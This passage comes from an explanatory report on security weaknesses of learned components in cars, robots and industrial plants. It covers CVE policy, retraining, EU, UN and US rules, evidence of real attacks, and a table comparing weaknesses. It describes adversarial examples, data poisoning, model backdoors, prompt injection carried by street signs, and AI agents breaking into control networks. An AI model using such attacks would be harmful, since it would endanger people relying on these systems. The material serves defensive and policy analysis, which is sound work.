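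NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping almost all models off the CVE list. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes on hostile input. On this view, an application that uses a model should control who can query the model and detect hostile inputs. NVIDIA also argues that a CVE number for a weakness all models share would not help anyone work out what to fix. It makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because owners can look for the specific file and replace it.

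This argument is stronger for an online service than for a car, because a car's operator cannot control who puts things in front of its camera. Some attacks are also more specific to certain models than NVIDIA acknowledges. For example, transferred patches worked well on robot models derived from OpenVLA but had little effect on π0-FAST. If that weakness had a number, owners of OpenVLA's derivatives could use it to identify which machines to examine. NVIDIA also supplies AI models, so it has an interest in who is held responsible.

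The CVE Program's view is closer to NVIDIA's. According to minutes of a CVE Board meeting, the program's AI working group has drafted a playbook that places most problems in applications rather than in models.

### Retraining as repair

Retraining can correct some of a model's mistakes but cause new ones. Suppose a model that reads signs makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures before retraining and 150 afterwards. It may have corrected 170 old mistakes and made 120 new ones. An engineer who compares only the totals would miss the new mistakes, some of which might be on more dangerous signs. Retraining can also fail to remove the original problem, as it did with Huang and colleagues' backdoor.

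A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. After a small software patch, assessors can concentrate on the code that changed and whatever depends on it. After retraining, the old test drives are evidence about a different model. If the safety case requires fewer than one missed sign in 100,000 approaches, the number of flawless approaches *n* needed for 95 per cent confidence satisfies

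**(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05**

so *n* is about 300,000. A developer can rerun recorded drives cheaply, but a recording doesn't show what would have happened next if the new model had steered differently.

### What the law requires

The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Weaknesses covered | Who must comply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
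| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploitable weaknesses in connected products | Mainly manufacturers | Risk assessment, technical documentation, declaration of conformity |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Corruption of safety-related software and data | Mainly manufacturers | Technical documentation, with outside assessment for some learned safety components |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks on vehicles | Vehicle manufacturers | Certified security management and approval of each vehicle type |
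| UN Regulation 156 | Unsafe or tampered updates | Vehicle manufacturers | Certified update management and records of software versions |
| US medical-device law, section 524B | Vulnerabilities in connected devices | Companies seeking approval | Plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and a software inventory |

Article 15 of the AI Act (2024) is the most specific about learned components. It defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which seems broad enough to include planted instructions. However, it requires measures against these attacks only "where appropriate" and sets no maximum attack success rate.

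Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, which include safety components in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws.

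The tank's pressure detector probably falls into the earlier group, since the AI Act's preamble lists water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. The preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so these duties may not apply to a detector used only to detect intruders.

A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Unplanned retraining might count as such a change, which gives a supplier a reason not to retrain an old model even when it has a known weakness. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

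Responsibility for repairs can also pass to another company. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had ruled out high-risk use. Component suppliers must normally agree in writing to give similar help, but those who publish components under a free licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A firm that builds a detector for a water plant on a free specialised model may therefore have to repair it without the model publisher's help.

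Robot arms are machinery, and the July regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from corruption. It also requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, a phrase that better fits components that keep learning than those with fixed parameters. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, notes that AI standards under this regulation are not yet available, though its basic safety requirements still apply.

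### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act (2024) apply from 11 September 2026 and also cover products sold before then. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

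A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration doesn't qualify. A manufacturer that can't distinguish an adversarial sticker from mud, or data poisoning from drift, may never have the evidence that would require it to report.

Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. This requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a manufacturer could argue that a safeguard makes a neural network's susceptibility to adversarial examples unexploitable in practice. If that susceptibility always counted as an exploitable vulnerability, hardly any product with a neural network could comply. The Act also requires security updates to be separate from functional ones where technically feasible, but retraining a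 model usually changes its security and functionality together.

Under the European Union's July regulation, a high-risk AI system satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One is that the manufacturer's declaration shows that the system has the level of protection Article 15 requires. Encryption and passwords alone would therefore not be enough where poisoning is a relevant risk.

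### Cars and medical devices

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover cars, and Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Carmakers instead follow UN Regulations 155 and 156, which the EU has required for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply these regulations, so they do not bind Waymo in San Francisco.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to assess risks, test its countermeasures and keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near the gearbox. The original list does not name data poisoning or adversarial examples, so how they are treated depends largely on the manufacturer's risk assessment and the approval authority. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect against tampered updates and check whether each update affects an approved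 part of the vehicle. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the update goes out.

Section 524B has applied to connected medical devices in the United States since March 2023 and has no requirements specific to learned components. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats a manufacturer should consider, but it is not binding.

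### When certification delays a repair

The Food and Drug Administration generally lets a medical device manufacturer install a change without a new review if the change only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. A new password check can meet that condition, but retraining a model that reads scans probably can't, because it may also change how the model reads them.

Attackers can use a known weakness while assessors are still reviewing the fix, but a faulty update released early reaches every machine that installs it. In an invented example, 1,000 cars share a sign reader with a known weakness, and reviewing the retrained model takes 90 days. If each day brings a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody uses the weakness against one car, an average of 0.09 cars would be affected during the review. Releasing the model at once carries a 5 per cent chance of a new fault in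 all 1,000 cars, or 50 affected cars on average, so waiting is much better. But if one attack could reach the whole fleet, for instance through false map data, an average of 90 cars would be affected during the review, and the quick release would be better.

Regulators can shorten the wait by approving certain changes in advance. The AI Act lets the provider of a system that keeps learning describe planned changes in the first assessment, so that they don't require a new one. The Food and Drug Administration accepts a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out what the manufacturer may change in a model, how it will test the result and what the risks are. Such plans suit routine retraining on new data, but defending against a newly discovered attack may require a change the plan doesn't cover.

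A designer can also make the safety case depend less on the model. If the tank's safety case depends on the float switch, the owner can retrain the controller without repeating the tests of the switch. This is harder for a car's sign reader, because no simple device can detect that the car has missed a stop sign.

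## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Security specialists disagree about whether attacks on learned components are a new kind of problem or a harder version of a familiar one. The answer affects who should deal with these attacks. A plant's existing security staff can take on a harder version of a familiar problem with extra training, but their usual methods may miss a new kind.

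Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls attacks on AI "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. Applied to physical systems, the argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can make a learned component fail even if its code contains no error.
2. Patches and access control cannot remove this weakness.
3. The attacker can reach the component's inputs without entering a network.
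4. Attackers will take advantage of this.

Conventional security is therefore insufficient. Comiter's leading example is $1.50 worth of tape that makes a self-driving car see a stop sign as a green light. The 2018 experiment cited for this example caused a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a less dramatic error. When Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested production cars, most attacks of this type had no effect.

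### Failure without a coding error

Learned components can fail without a coding error. The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs did its arithmetic correctly and still gave the answer the attacker wanted. By contrast, traditional vulnerabilities are "generally a result of programmer or user error", according to Comiter.

The first premise holds only generally, and some of the exceptions are important. Rowhammer can corrupt a program that has no bugs. Triton exploited a protocol that required no authentication, a poor design decision that the code implemented correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, uses a definition of vulnerability that covers design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as software defects. By that definition, the first premise doesn't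 distinguish learned components from other components.

Comiter's own historical comparison also suggests that the weakness predates machine learning. Before D-Day, the Allies set out inflatable tanks opposite Calais, and German analysts who identified tanks by their shapes and markings mistook the decoys for an army. If learned models fail for the same reason, the weakness affects anything that recognises objects by their appearance, including people.

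The case for a difference in kind is stronger if it rests on the lack of a specification. An engineer can write down the rule missing from the protocol that Triton used, which is that the controller must reject commands from unauthorised senders, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for an image classifier. Musser and colleagues add that it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, sunglasses make a face harder to recognise, but a person may wear them either to evade a camera or to block the sun.

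### Patches and passwords

For attacks on AI, Comiter writes, "a robust IT department and 90-letter passwords won't save the day". One of the paper's examples is an air force that trains a model to recognise enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the air force protects its data and model perfectly, the enemy owns the aircraft and can measure the same signatures. It can then train a model of its own and design an attack on that. (The attack would still have to transfer to the original model, which isn't guaranteed.)

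But Comiter also concedes that access to data or model details helps with many attacks on AI, so ordinary defences make certain attacks harder. Access control protects well against someone who wants to edit a parameter file, but poorly against someone who leaves a patterned ball on a table. The second premise is therefore true of only some attacks on learned components.

In 2019, Comiter wrote that there was no concept of an "unattackable" AI system. That has since become less true, because certified defences such as PatchCleanser can rule out certain attacks for some images, though only within narrow limits.

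Conventional software also has flaws that nobody has found yet, even when its owner installs every patch. But a patch like the one for Heartbleed removes its flaw for good, while retraining an AI model may not remove the flaw it was meant to fix.

Retraining a model can at least make it harder to attack. Musser and colleagues point out that when an organisation updates its model often, or adapts it separately for each device, an attack that works on one version may fail on another. For this reason, Raff, Benaroch and Farris suggest replacing models regularly, for example every quarter, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). That advice suits a spam filter better than a car, because a carmaker may have to repeat its safety tests each time it replaces the AI model.

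Musser and colleagues reject the view that weaknesses in deep learning are "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities. The workshop's participants thought that existing processes for handling vulnerabilities could cover AI with some changes, and that the differences were too small to justify separate ones. They also warned against handing the work to existing security teams without training them, because assessing a model takes skills those teams often lack.

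### Reaching the input from outside

An article from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, describes machine learning as more susceptible to hacking than most software because an attacker may not need access to the network it runs on. Comiter goes further and claims that physical objects can now serve as tools of cyberattack "for the first time".

A loudspeaker can disturb a drone's gyroscope and a radio transmitter can falsify an incubator's temperature reading, whether or not either machine has a learned component. The third premise is about physical systems, and many learned components don't satisfy it. The pressure detector at the tank takes its readings from a sensor inside the plant, so an attacker has to get close to that sensor or gain access to the network.

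Systems that are both physical and learned have a new vulnerability. An attacker can mislead a car by changing a road sign, while the car's camera still works perfectly. Neither network defences nor a test of the camera would detect this. Ma, Guo and colleagues similarly argue that model flaws and ordinary cyber-physical flaws, taken separately, cannot explain many robot failures.

The law has a related gap. Much of the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on unauthorised access to a computer, and Musser and colleagues note that many attacks on AI may not involve such access. They advise against a new law for now, partly because other laws probably already forbid malicious attacks of this kind.

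### Confirmed attacks

The fourth premise is a claim about what people do, so no experiment on a model can establish it. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks on machine learning outside research. They drew mainly on a public collection of case studies kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They excluded cases that lacked independent details and cases that involved only human effort, which left eight.

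None of the eight concerned a vehicle, a robot or an industrial plant. Several were researchers' demonstrations, such as one that used a printed sticker on a hat to fool face recognition. One was a clear crime, in which fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to get past a government tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The deepfakes showed the victims' faces convincingly, so the fraud was more like using a forged passport than putting a sticker on a sign to make a model misread it.

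For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence of a real incident caused by the kind of optimised input that researchers study. The search would have missed any attack that the database recorded only as a car crash.

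Both searches therefore found no confirmed malicious attack on a learned component in a deployed physical system. They predate today's robot models and much of the growth in driverless taxis, so they can't rule out a more recent attack.

One later case comes close. In July 2023, activists opposed to robotaxis in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The interference was deliberate, worked on cars in public service, and required no network access. However, a car with a cone on its bonnet should arguably stop, and a hand-written rule might have stopped it too.

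### Blurred logos and misspelt names

The gradients in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper measure how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, which an attacker can use to choose changes. To find out whether criminals use them, the researchers examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses learned image classifiers to recognise company logos and login forms.

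In July 2022 the phishing detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them, picked out 100 possible adversarial examples, and studied those closely. In 25 of them the phishers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred its logo, and in 20 they had cropped the image. Many pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none of them requires any calculation.

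The sample favours this result because it contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, and a well-optimised attack might make a detector confidently wrong. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, a network without adversarial training had an average confidence of 97.6 per cent on the altered digits it misread. Pages that fooled the detector in this way would never have reached the company's analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients even for the pages they studied. In their conference slides (2023), they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

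*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim about network intrusion detectors but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so it adds little new evidence.

Gradients may also matter less than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can make random changes to an input, keep the best one and repeat. The phishing pages show that criminals do attack learned components in ordinary information systems, and that simple tricks are often enough.

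Apruzzese and colleagues explain attackers' choice of tricks by the effort required, which is hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries, but its two experts finished on day 42. The person who came third used 608 queries and finished on day 12. For an attacker with a copy of the model, the 204,800 queries behind Han and colleagues' robot patch may likewise take less effort than a few weeks of expert work.

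An attacker's other options also matter. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can steal the sign without knowing anything about the car's software. But a missing sign endangers every driver, and somebody will probably report it, while a sticker that makes only one company's cars misread the sign could stay up for months.

Comiter expected the technical barrier to attacking AI to fall quickly. Deepfakes also depend on advanced methods, yet people without technical training made them as soon as somebody packaged the methods in an app. Comiter thought doing the same for attacks on AI would be "a weekend project". The comparison shows that such attacks can become easy, but people had an immediate use for deepfakes, and few have an obvious reason to make a stranger's car miss a sign.

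### Attacks that nobody recognises

A lack of reports may only mean that victims don't notice attacks or don't disclose them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that their security engineers mostly had no means of detecting an attack on a model. One interviewee called such attacks an "unknown unknown". The organisations apparently had no cars or drones, so the finding may not apply to companies that have them.

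Musser and colleagues add that detection can require machine-learning expertise, that companies have little incentive to disclose what they find, and that no trusted forum exists for sharing it. By contrast, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners that tried to estimate unpublicised incidents, concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents.

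How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose the victim recognises and reports 5 per cent of attacks. The chance of hearing about none of *n* attacks is then

**0.95ⁿ**

which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 59. Silence would be good evidence that there have not been hundreds of attacks, but it would be compatible with dozens. If half of all attacks became public, five would be enough to make complete silence unlikely.

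The figure probably differs between types of attack. Investigators examine a fatal crash closely and might find a patterned sticker on the nearest sign. They usually don't examine a car that brakes for no apparent reason as closely, and the attacker may have removed the sticker by the time anyone looks.

### Scripts for industrial controllers

Attackers demonstrably break into ordinary equipment. In August 2026, five US agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory about attacks on a widely used family of programmable logic controllers. The attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and run outdated software or have weak or default passwords. They use AI to write scripts that exploit published flaws, and disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts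 can read and change a controller's memory and control program.

The targets include energy, water and chemical plants, and some of the targeted models are safety controllers like those Triton attacked. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. The agencies list equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but do not report that any have happened. They do not name the attackers, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) mentions earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers who targeted exposed controllers from several makers.

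Here the attackers use AI, but their target can be a controller that contains no machine learning. According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the time and skill such an attack requires. The recommended defences are conventional: making an inventory, installing patches, taking controllers off the internet, setting proper passwords and monitoring for unusual connections. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems.

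*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in an October laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on isolated industrial equipment. The models started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The OT Cyber Coalition is referring to attacks like these when it calls AI-enabled threats to operational technology "no longer hypothetical", and they make conventional security more urgent.

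Commercial robots also have conventional flaws. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The Bluetooth set-up feature used the same encryption keys in every robot and did not properly check the data it received, so a stranger within range could take full control. A compromised robot could then attack other robots nearby. An attacker with this access could move the robot's legs without misleading its vision model. A software update can change the keys and add the missing check.

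### How much accuracy to give up

Conventional security can be insufficient even if the fourth premise is false. Cardenas reached that conclusion about control systems, including those without AI. But an owner with a limited budget needs to know how much to spend on protecting the model, which depends on how often attackers will try to fool it.

Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that come from an attacker, and *z* the accuracy it would lose if its developers made it robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust one makes errors at the same rate on all inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

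**(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z**

which simplifies to *z* = *A* × *p*. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 95 − 0.95 = 94.05 per cent.

For a car's sign reader, attacks might make up one input in a million. The owner should then accept only about one extra error in a million. An error caused by an attacker may cost more, because the attacker can choose the most dangerous junction. If it costs *r* times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

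**z = rpA ÷ (1 − p + rp)**

With *r* = 1,000, the acceptable loss of accuracy is still only about 0.095 percentage points. Robust training often reduces accuracy by more than that, and Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

The calculation supports spending on other defences first, but it treats *p* as fixed. A weakness that becomes easy to exploit will attract more attackers. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve only their conventional security. They already advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take the risk seriously. The calculation also assumes that errors happen one at a time, which is wrong for a fleet in which one false input could mislead every car.

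### The weaknesses compared

The table separates what physical action adds to each weakness from what learning adds.

| Weakness | Conventional counterpart | New because the system is physical | New because a component is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor readings | False entries in a database | Sound, light or radio can falsify a reading before any computer handles it | Little, unless a model later trains on the readings |
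| Adversarial examples | Malware altered to evade a virus scanner | A printed object can mislead the system through an accurate camera, but has to work at many distances and in changing light | No faulty line of code exists, and nobody can write a full specification of the right answers |
| Data poisoning | Tampered records | An attacker can poison the archive through a sensor or a robot demonstration | The damage stays in the parameters after somebody corrects the records |
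| Backdoors | Logic bombs | The trigger can be an ordinary object or a robot's starting pose | Reviewers have no suspicious line to find, and for some networks no efficient test exists |
| Model tampering | Altered settings | A changed number can move a machine | Without a trusted copy, nobody knows what a parameter should be |
| Model theft | Stolen software | A thief can buy a robot and extract the model from it | Queries alone can yield a working imitation |
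| Prompt injection | SQL injection, forged memos | A sign in the street can carry the instruction, and robots must obey some signs | The model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data |
| Errors in a control loop | A wrong figure that other programs reuse | Feedback can correct an error or amplify it, and some damage is irreversible | One wrong movement can put the robot in a situation missing from its training data |
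| Shared dependence | One faulty update that crashes many computers | Stopped machines block roads and each other | Every copy of a model has the same unknown errors |
| Slow repair | Unpatched software | Equipment lasts for decades, and changes can affect safety certificates | Retraining may fail to remove the weakness and may cause new errors |
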